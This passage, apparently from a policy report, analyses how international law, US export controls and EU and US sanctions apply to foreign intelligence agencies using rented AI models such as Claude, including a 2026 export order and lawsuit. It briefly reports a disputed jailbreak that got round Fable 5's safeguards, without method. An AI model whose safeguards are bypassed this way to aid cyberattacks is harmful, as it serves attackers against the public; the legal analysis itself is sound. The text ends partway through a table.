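The view that tools do not matter has a weakness here. Chatham House notes that these tests date from a time when proxies depended on states for their weapons, whereas anyone can now buy cyber tools off the shelf. Rented AI models add to the problem because a contractor who needs little more than a subscription, like the consultant in Mali, leaves less evidence of government control, such as training, equipment or seconded staff. Fewer operations will therefore satisfy the rule, even though it is unchanged.

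The example of the Malian consultant also shows that a state can be responsible even if a contractor's work is not attributable to it. If the intelligence service told the consultant to remove the warrant requirement, the change is attributable to Mali under article 8. If the consultant removed it on their own initiative, the programming may have been a private act, but an intelligence officer who then uses the software to open someone's file without a warrant is acting for Mali under article 4.

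**Adoption after the event (article 11).** A state can become responsible for a private act by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. The ICJ found in 1980 that Iran had done so when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran and kept it going. Praise alone is not enough, and Chatham House gives the example of Vladimir Putin's 2017 remarks about patriotic hackers, which would probably not have met the test. Article 11 will seldom apply to concealed AI accounts, since a government that hid the operation is unlikely to claim it later.

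**Helping another state (article 16).** A state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the act. The United States does not meet this test merely because an American company sold a subscription to a foreign agency, since the sale is the company's act. (Whether a provider's acts can ever count as a state's is a separate dispute.) The position would be different if a government itself provided an AI service to help a foreign agency abduct its critics, and might be different if a government approved a company's sale for that purpose. Supplier states that license individual customers may therefore take on a legal risk that they avoid by staying out of the transaction.

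### Espionage and sovereignty

Once the act is attributed to a state, the next step is to identify the obligation it broke. This is hard for espionage because, although most countries punish foreign spies under their own law, no general treaty bans spying in peacetime and governments everywhere do it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies online, reflects this practice. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the method used may do so. Copying a ministry's email would therefore normally be lawful under international law, but disabling its mail server to get at the email might not be.

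Officials have sometimes been open about this tolerance. After intruders took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from a US government agency in 2015, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki (2026) cites the remark in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* and divides states into three camps by what they think sovereignty forbids.

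France and the African Union believe that getting into another state's systems without permission violates that state's sovereignty, even if it does no harm. The common position of the African Union's 55 member states describes as unlawful "any unauthorized access by a State into the ICT infrastructure" on foreign territory. Most Western governments, like the *Tallinn Manual*, require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with an inherently governmental function. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule online and relies on the ban on intervention, which requires coercion. The United States has avoided committing to a position.

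If the African Union is right, states have little freedom left to spy through computer networks. Kurosaki thinks the law is moving that way and that AI will speed up the change. The original model still works after a foreign agency copies its parameters, so under their own positions, Britain and the United States have no clear legal complaint when their most valuable AI systems are stolen this way. Both governments therefore have a new reason to want a stricter rule.

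But states can have a reason to change position without doing so, and customary law depends on what states do and accept as law. Kurosaki anticipates the reply that states keep breaking into one another's networks. Citing the Nicaragua judgment, he argues that a state that denies a breach, as China and Russia have done, leaves the rule intact, whereas one that claims a right to act weakens it. This argument is sound but limited, because intelligence agencies deny operations for many reasons, including to protect their sources, and would do so whether or not they thought the operations lawful. Their denials are therefore weak evidence that they accept a ban.

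Even the African Union's rule would not cover much of what state users have done with AI, such as looking up the route of a public march or drafting a recruitment email from a fake consultancy, because neither involves a break-in. Propaganda is also hard to bring under the ban on intervention, which applies only to coercion. Chatham House thinks that a large disinformation campaign could be coercive in some circumstances, for example if it discouraged vaccination during a pandemic. A radio item in Bangui praising Russia is probably not coercive, particularly when the Central African government welcomes it.

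### Whether the supplier state must act

Suppose Anthropic tells the US government that a foreign agency is using Claude against a third country. The argument that the US must then act starts with the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

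Lawyers call this duty due diligence, and UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) identifies it as the source of the UN norm on territory. The CCDCOE's *National position of Estonia (2021)* says that Estonia accepts a responsibility to make reasonable efforts of this kind. In July South Africa told the UN that a state must take reasonable steps once it has notice of harmful activity coming from its territory. According to Chatham House, most states that have published a position on international law in cyberspace regard the duty as binding, as do the EU and the African Union.

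Knowledge is often the hardest thing to prove in such cases, and a provider's report supplies it. Because Albania was at fault for failing to warn, a natural reading of the duty would require the supplier state at least to alert the target. The state might also have to ensure that the provider closes the accounts and keeps the evidence.

The opposite answer is that the United States, home to the most important providers, has no obligation. Chatham House lists it, along with the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand, among the states that do not regard due diligence as customary law in this field. Even if the United States accepted a duty of due diligence, three difficulties would remain.

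- The operation must be wrongful. If copying a ministry's email breaks no rule, there may be nothing that the supplier state has to stop, so the quarrel over sovereignty carries over into this one.
- The supplier state's territory must be in use. A model may write malicious code in an American data centre while the attack itself runs from the operator's computers elsewhere. If a cloud company hosts the model in another country, the duty might fall on that country instead.
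- The duty is to make a reasonable effort, not to guarantee a result. Providers have often closed the accounts before the government has had time to do anything.

The affirmative answer is most convincing for an operation that is still causing damage, and least convincing for a theft of documents that has already ended. But the United States would find it politically difficult to dismiss the norm on territory, because in July its delegation urged the mechanism to spend its time implementing the eleven norms that states "have already committed to". France and Switzerland have also said that a breach of due diligence can justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim may take to make the wrongdoer stop. In their view, a supplier state that ignored a warning could itself become a target of countermeasures.

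### A Russian intrusion and a Malian platform

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 may be Midnight Blizzard, which carried out the SolarWinds intrusion. British and American authorities blamed that intrusion on Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. If the same service was responsible here, article 4 applies and nobody has to prove effective control. Whether Russia broke the law then depends largely on where the victim was.

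Russia and Ukraine are at war, so the law of armed conflict governs operations against Ukraine. That law has long allowed armies to gather information about the enemy. If the drone manufacturers whose mailboxes the group copied were Ukrainian, the theft itself was probably not unlawful, even though the invasion was. Using the same access to disable a hospital would have been unlawful.

Elsewhere in Europe, the peacetime rules apply. In France's view, copying a national prosecutor's mail violates sovereignty. Under the *Tallinn Manual* approach, it probably does not unless it also interferes with the prosecutor's work, and the British approach would require coercion. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives embassies additional protection by making their archives and correspondence inviolable, but lawyers disagree about how far this binds states other than the host country.

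The theft from a North African technology authority is the clearest violation under the position of the African Union, to which every North African state belongs. That position does not bind Russia by itself. But Russia also insists on its own "information sovereignty" in its information security doctrine, as Kurosaki notes, so Moscow would find it awkward to argue that other states have none.

If the intrusion was unlawful, the victim state can take proportionate countermeasures, which might include disabling the servers the group uses. If it was lawful, the state can still expel diplomats or impose sanctions, which normally don't require a prior breach. These options are the same whether or not the group used Claude, as supporters of the view would expect. But supporters also have to accept that one of the most damaging known uses of a rented model may have been largely lawful.

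Lakana 360, the Malian surveillance platform, is a stronger example for those who hold this view. Human rights law applies to it, although the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention do not help because there is no foreign victim state. Mali has been a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights since 1974, and article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy and correspondence. An officer who uses the platform to skip a court order that Malian law requires breaks that law, which makes the interference unlawful under the Covenant as well. The platform's nationwide coverage may also make the interference arbitrary, since even surveillance that domestic law permits has to be necessary and proportionate. If the files led to abductions, other rights would be at stake too.

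These obligations still apply now that the platform is no longer covered by Anthropic's terms or any American licence. A resident of Bamako can, in principle, complain to the UN Human Rights Committee after trying the national courts. But the committee cannot force Mali to comply, and people rarely know that an intelligence service has a file on them. Other parties to the Covenant have a legal interest in Mali's compliance, but they seldom bring such complaints against one another.

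Human rights law does not bind every user state equally. Iran is a party to the Covenant, so its residents have a similar argument against the units that built tools for the Arman system. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so people whom Chinese police monitor with Claude cannot rely on article 17 as a treaty obligation. It is also disputed whether a state owes human rights duties to dissidents abroad whom it only monitors remotely.

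### Voluntary norms and private providers

Critics of this view object that the norms are voluntary and barely cover rented services or the companies that run them. Russia argued in July that states can observe voluntary rules but can really implement only treaty obligations. Iran said the new UN convention against cybercrime would have been unnecessary if existing law were enough. China, Cuba and Algeria also support a binding instrument. The providers' reports list three of these governments as user states, and France remarked that the keenest advocates of a new treaty are the ones violating existing law. This is a fair reason to doubt their motives, but it does not refute their argument.

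A better answer is that the norms supplement binding law. The prohibition on force, the ban on intervention and the Covenant bind states whether or not they follow the eleven norms. A treaty would also need the consent of the states whose conduct it was meant to change. Small states also worry about the effort of negotiating one. Kiribati, which sent three people to the July session, said that negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken three years and almost all its capacity, after which "our networks at home were not one day better defended". It wants help using existing law before anyone negotiates more. Brazil sees no contradiction between applying existing law now and adding specific obligations later.

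Enforcement is the harder problem. Chatham House finds that governments have often publicly accused one another of cyber operations, but that none has explicitly called such an operation a breach of international law. Some lack evidence they can publish, and others prefer to keep the rules vague because they run similar operations. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on North Korea that described the country's hacking in detail. International law is unlikely to deter a state agency from misusing a commercial service such as Claude if victims do not invoke it, and states would be just as reluctant to invoke a new treaty.

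The complaint about providers is harder to answer. The norms apply to states, so they do not require a company to keep logs, warn a target or tell any government what it has found. Under one norm, states should prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools, but a model that also has ordinary uses, such as translation and writing payroll software, does not fit that description. Companies and researchers with the relevant knowledge are also not guaranteed a place in the mechanism. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied, and a single state's objection was enough to block an applicant.

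Supporters can reply that international law usually leaves the regulation of companies to national governments, as it does with banks and telephone networks. States could also agree on how the current norms apply to AI services instead of writing new norms. For instance, they might accept that a provider's report to its government counts as notice under the norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The thematic group on security problems could take this up in December, although it can only make recommendations and any state can block their adoption.

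Such clarification would not settle whether espionage with a rented model should be lawful. States that spy have reasons to keep the present tolerance of espionage, and they regard it as a choice rather than a gap in the law. But that tolerance developed when watching thousands of people required a large trained staff, which limited surveillance without any legal rule. The Chinese unit that investigates religious groups has largely escaped that limit by using an AI assistant, and the law of espionage has no threshold based on volume.

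## The view that the supplier's government should control access

A government does not have to show that a foreign agency's spying breaks international law before it stops a company from equipping that agency. People who want the supplier state to decide who abroad may use its companies' AI models see this as a major advantage, because international law tolerates much espionage.

Holders of this view regard the strongest models as security assets, like advanced chips or missile parts. A model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them may do so for anyone who gets past its safeguards. The provider sees an account and its prompts, while a government may also know from its own intelligence work who is behind the account. The government can also weigh a refusal against its other goals with the country concerned. If Anthropic turns an agency away, the agency can try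 OpenAI, but a licensing rule can bind every domestic provider, with criminal penalties for breaking it.

At least one provider accepts part of this argument. Days before the US order of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the state should be able to stop or discourage a company from releasing a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". But his proposal concerned whether a model should be released at all, whereas export rules determine which foreigners may have it.

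### What US law treats as an export

The American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. An export ordinarily means sending or taking such an item out of the United States. The regulations also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or use.

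A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a company in California releases either to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

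Much depends on what "release" means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has traditionally used the word to mean the transfer of something that reveals the technology, typically source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release.

This is why BIS long left remote use of software unregulated. Someone who runs a program on another company's computers gets the results but never receives the program, so BIS regarded cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them widely, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. By that reasoning, a foreign ministry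 that sends prompts to Claude receives only text, so the model is not exported.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added the weights of certain advanced closed AI models to its control list. It did so through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and imposed a worldwide licence requirement. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

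Even if the rule had been in force, it would have made little difference to subscribers, because they never receive the weights. It would have applied if a provider wanted to put a copy of its model in a foreign data centre, or if a foreign agency tried to buy a copy.

Congress has considered going further. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would allow BIS to require licences for remote access to controlled items and to punish violations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters mostly talk about chips. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, complains in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that foreign adversaries can use the cloud to access advanced AI chips they are not allowed to buy. The bill's sponsor,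 Mike Lawler, made the same argument in his office's statement *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026), which calls the gap a loophole.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm. It was still pending at the end of June, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since. Passing the bill would not by itself make Claude or ChatGPT subject to licensing, because BIS would still have to decide which models to control and for whom.

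### The rules on foreign intelligence services

Two sections of the regulations deal directly with foreign intelligence, and both apply to ordinary items as well as advanced ones. Section 744.22 requires a licence to export any item covered by the regulations if the exporter knows that it is for a "military-intelligence end user" of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia or Venezuela, or of a country that Washington embargoes or lists as a supporter of terrorism, such as Iran or North Korea. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. It can also send a company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach such a user.

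Section 744.6 regulates what Americans do, whether or not they export anything. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended it to bar US persons, including companies, from performing "any contract, service, or employment" that they know will support military intelligence in the covered countries, unless they have a licence. If a provider knows that its customer is Russian military intelligence, the subscription is such a service, even if no technology leaves the United States.

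But the definition covers only military intelligence. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines the users as intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed services or a national guard. It names Russia's GRU, the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. The definition leaves out Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) and China's Ministry of State Security because they are civilian bodies.

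The regulations deal with civilian services under section 744.21, which restricts exports to military users. That section is weaker than the military-intelligence rule BIS wrote in 2021. At that time, section 744.21 applied only to a list of specified items, and the ban on support does not extend to the users it covers.

If an officer of the GRU and an officer of the SVR each asked an American provider for a subscription and said who they worked for, selling one to the GRU would break the ban on support. That ban does not cover the SVR, and section 744.21 does not apply either if remote use of a model is not an export. In that case, these rules would allow the provider to knowingly sell the SVR a subscription, though sanctions or the provider's own policies might still prevent the sale. This gap matters because Anthropic's most damaging espionage case, GTG-20006, may well involve the SVR,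 and the company's cases also include a local bureau of Chinese state security.

Suppose that the GRU officer signs up as a student in Prague. The provider does not know that it is supporting military intelligence, so it has not broken the ban, but it cannot lawfully continue once it finds out. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. The statement was about chips and services used to train AI models for parties from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, not about subscriptions to finished models. Still, a provider that ignored obvious signs that a customer worked for the GRU would be taking a legal risk, although a provider that stores no prompts would have fewer signs to notice.

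### The 2024 proposal

In December 2022, Congress gave BIS the power to close the civilian gap by extending the law on US persons' activities to foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". In July 2024, BIS (2024) proposed using that power to replace "military-intelligence end user" with "intelligence end user". The new term would have covered any government intelligence organisation, civilian or military, and anyone performing intelligence functions on its behalf. It would have applied to 45 countries and destinations, including Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as China and Russia.

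The proposal also listed information technology services for "ordinary business activities" among the kinds of support that would need a licence. An intelligence service's subscription to a language model for translation or correspondence could easily fit that description, though BIS did not have language models in mind.

The table compares the ban on support with the proposal, assuming that the provider knows who the customer is.

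| Customer | Existing ban on support | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's GRU | Covered | Covered |
| Russia's SVR | Not covered | Covered |
| China's Ministry of State Security | Not covered | Covered |
| Contractor doing intelligence work for the ministry | Not covered | Covered |
| Chinese municipal police | Not covered | Left to a separate proposal on security services |
| Intelligence service of the United Arab Emirates | Not covered | Covered |
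| Mali's intelligence service | Not covered | Not covered |

Mali is not among the 45, so even the broader rule would have allowed an American company to help build the Lakana 360 platform. Lists like these reflect the US government's security concerns and foreign relations, which are a poor guide to how an agency treats the people of its own country.

BIS does not appear to have adopted the proposal. A July 2026 copy of the regulations on the trade site CustomsMobile still has the old heading on military intelligence. The proposal would have moved the intelligence rules to a new section 744.24, but in November 2026 BIS used that number for a rule on data centres.

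### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 anywhere, or releasing either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which follows a Bloomberg report.

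Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) gives the power to send is-informed letters about military intelligence. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The reason stated in the letter was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

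Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick the twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding on military intelligence, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for identifying emerging technologies.

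In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted in the letter "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards. The letter did not lift the requirement for Fable 5.

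Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, in a letter described in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), refers to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. The wording implies that the models or their safeguards had changed.

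In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Even if the statute did not require a review, the lack of one weakens the case for government control. Governments are supposed to be better judges than companies because they can combine what their diplomats, soldiers and spies know, and this order went through no formal process for doing that.

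### What the government and Anthropic say happened

David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

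Anthropic said a tester found a narrow jailbreak and, through it, a handful of minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government knew about these before Fable 5 came out, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If this account is right, the order was at best an overreaction to a weakness that was not specific to Anthropic.

The two sides agree that someone got around the safeguards but disagree about how much that person could then do. Outsiders cannot settle this without the test results, which is why the members of Congress asked for them. Some of the government's later behaviour fits its account. It eased the order as Anthropic addressed the risks, and it would have had little reason to drop the controls after 18 days if it had only wanted to punish the company.

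Other facts favour Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the problem. Rozenshtein also reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. The danger may still have been real, but a decision is hard to trust when its criteria are secret and the government is in a dispute with the company.

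The stated reason also fits Sacks's account poorly. A jailbreak would help an American criminal as much as a Russian officer, yet the letter restricted only foreign persons. A licence requirement for foreigners would be an odd way to keep a dangerous product off the market, although the government could impose one immediately.

Officials had a better argument for covering every foreigner. State users hide behind foreign phone numbers, front companies and resellers, so a rule limited to known GRU officers would miss most of the people it was meant to stop. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide restriction on almost any product an intelligence service might want. The argument needs a threshold for how dangerous a model must be, and the letter did not set one.

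### Whether access to a model is an export

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law. Rozenshtein finds a plausible legal framework for it but thinks its strength depends on whether Commerce was controlling the model's weights, its outputs or all access to it.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the provider's computers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

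A model's answer may itself be technology if it explains how to build controlled software for cyberattacks, because the definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items. The provider has clearly released such an answer to the person who reads it. Harvard Law Review argues, however, that the letter named the models, not particular outputs, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone make. An answer that nobody has requested is also only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

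The letter restricted access itself, which is the hardest position to defend. The best argument for it may be that access allows distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough access allows a rival to reproduce the model's abilities, Commerce could argue that access amounts to releasing the technology.

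Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chatbot a controlled release, because the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code one. Object code is the version of a program that the computer runs, and a skilled engineer can work backwards from it, slowly and imperfectly, to the source code that people write and read. Yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export.

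The comparison works for foreign users inside the United States, since the exemption for object code applies to deemed exports. A simpler objection for users abroad is that only the answers, not the model, cross the border.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exemption for software already in wide circulation. This argument seems weaker, because a company that says it never handed over the model will have trouble also arguing that it has distributed the model widely.

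Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown argues that the House would hardly have voted to give BIS authority over remote access if BIS already had it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 does not determine the meaning of a 2018 law. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they are BIS's own interpretation. An agency can change its interpretation, but it normally has to explain why, and the letter did not explain the change.

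Even if access is an export, the order went far beyond the risk it described. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the section this broadly. The ban on support would have avoided the question of whether access is an export, but Lutnick did not rely on it, and it could hardly have justified a worldwide order because most foreign customers have nothing to do with military intelligence.

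Judging by the published rules, the critics have the stronger argument about access. The argument for controlling particular outputs is more promising than the one for controlling access, but it would have led to a narrower order.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, brought these questions to court on 23 June. It had used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and it has employees in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some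 economic restrictions.

Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted and may have left the court with nothing to decide, although American courts can still hear a case if the government could easily repeat what it did. No ruling has been reported, so whether access to a hosted model is an export remains unsettled.

### Developments after the withdrawal

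The US government has also used voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already set up a way for AI companies to work with the government before releasing their strongest models. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. The developer called this a short-term step. Such an arrangement avoids the legal problem because the company agrees to it, but a foreign customer who is left out has no licence to apply for or decision to appeal.

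Mayer Brown suggests a more regular method, in which BIS would publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know in advance whether it needed a licence. BIS could do this through its holding category for technologies that it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent rule. Rozenshtein would go further and have Congress write the standards and the procedure.

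BIS's rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to chips. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, other countries under US arms embargoes, or Macau. BIS wants to prevent those companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. In a press release, BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

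According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100s. The rule is aimed at companies that rent computing power in bulk, and an intelligence service with a few dozen subscriptions needs far less than that.

The rule's legal design is more cautious than the June order. BIS put the licence requirement on the chip itself, which crosses a border, rather than declaring that renting a chip through the cloud is an export. Whether a licence is required depends on what the data centre will do with the chip. That method would not work for Claude running in an American data centre, because nothing physical leaves the country.

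The same rule formally abolished the control on model weights. As of early December 2026, US export law therefore does not generally require a licence for foreign use of a hosted model. The ban on supporting military intelligence still applies, and BIS could use the 2022 amendment to extend it to civilian services without waiting for Congress or deciding whether a prompt and its answer are an export.

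## Sanctions that forbid AI services to named states

A government imposes sanctions by naming a person, an agency or a country and forbidding the companies under its authority to deal with it. Export controls apply to items, so someone has to show that an item left the country or reached a foreign person. If sanctions ban services, providing a Claude subscription to the named party is a breach whether or not the subscription counts as an export.

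Since 25 November 2025, European Union sanctions have explicitly barred European providers from giving the Russian government, or any organisation established in Russia, access to an AI model. The United States has no such explicit ban, but its sanctions on Iran and on particular intelligence services are broad enough to cover AI subscriptions.

### The EU ban on AI services to Russia

EU governments adopted the ban on 23 October 2025 in their 19th package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) adds AI to Article 5n, which lists services that Europeans may not provide to the Russian state or Russian organisations. The ban covers "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference" (inference means running a model to get an answer).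 The list already included IT consultancy. But the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of official answers to companies' questions, explains that IT consultancy generally does not include cloud services, so the older rule probably did not cover hosted models.

The Commission's answers describe two kinds of banned AI service. One is access to a hosted model, whether for text, images, translation, transcription or code. The other is access to computers and software that customers use to train, adapt or run their own models. A separate entry in the list bans renting out graphics processors. It sets no minimum quantity, unlike the American rule of November 2026 on chips in data centres. Publishing an open-weight model for anyone to download seems to fall outside these bans, since the developer hosts nothing for the Russian user.

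The regulation binds EU nationals wherever they live, companies incorporated in the EU, and other companies for the business they do there. Mistral, the French AI developer, must therefore comply, and so must an American provider's Irish subsidiary. The regulation does not bind an American parent company that serves a customer in Kazan from California. A European provider that sells through a subsidiary in Dubai may still breach the ban, because the Commission says this could count as providing the service indirectly.

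The word "indirectly" also affects which customers the ban covers. A company incorporated in Cyprus may buy AI services even if its owner is Russian, unless the services are really for the benefit of a parent company in Russia. A Cypriot branch of a Russian company has no separate legal personality, so the ban applies to it in full. Private individuals in Russia may subscribe.

The package also requires prior authorisation for any service to the Russian government that the EU does not already ban. According to the regulation, this is meant to let officials check whether the service might add to Russia's military, technological or industrial capacity. The Commission reads the rule as covering even water and electricity for Russian embassies, though these are likely to be authorised because an embassy needs them to function. AI services are treated more strictly. They are not covered by the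 exception that applies to legal advice and IT consultancy for Russian embassies and consulates.

National authorities can permit AI services in other cases, including for humanitarian work, critical infrastructure, groups that promote democracy or human rights in Russia, and Russian companies owned by firms from the EU or partner countries. They can also permit services that Russians need to contribute to international open-source projects.

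Later packages have left the ban in place. The 20th, in April 2026, added managed security services to the list of banned services, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU tightens sanctions with a significant 20th sanctions package*. In the 21st, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014 concerning restrictive measures* (2026) changed Article 5n only to exempt computerised travel reservations. It also gave companies leaving Russia until the end of 2027 to seek permission to continue services while they withdraw. The 22nd, in October, added about 1,600 people and organisations to the sanctions list, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026).

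### American sanctions

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act allows the government to block property and prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces the detailed rules. Some rules target whole countries, and others target listed people and organisations.

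The Iranian programme, one of the broadest, prohibits Americans from supplying services to Iran or its government without a licence, so an American provider may not sell a subscription to an Iranian police unit. This prohibition applies without proof that the unit belongs to military intelligence, which the Commerce Department's ban on support requires.

US restrictions on serving Russian state bodies come mainly from OFAC's sanctions list. OFAC added the GRU and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, in December 2016. Americans may not provide services to a listed body or for its benefit, and the same ban automatically covers organisations at least 50 per cent owned by listed bodies. The SVR was not listed then, so a provider would have to check whether a later listing covers it. The EU ban avoids this problem because it applies to the entire Russian government.

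OFAC has also listed contractors. In January 2025 it sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, over its alleged role in Chinese state-sponsored hacking. Such a listing applies to the contractor even if the ministry that hired it is not listed, though the ministry can hire another contractor.

American sanctions on Russia already restrict certain "cloud-based services", according to the Harvard Law Review. These limits took effect in September 2024 and apply to cloud services for business-management software and for design and manufacturing software. They do not ban chatbots, but the same measure bars IT consultancy and design services, and a Moscow company that has Claude design its software may be receiving something close to such a service.

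The table shows how the two systems treat a general-purpose hosted model when the provider knows who the customer is and nobody has granted individual permission.

| Customer | EU ban on AI services | American sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's GRU | Forbidden | Forbidden, as a listed body |
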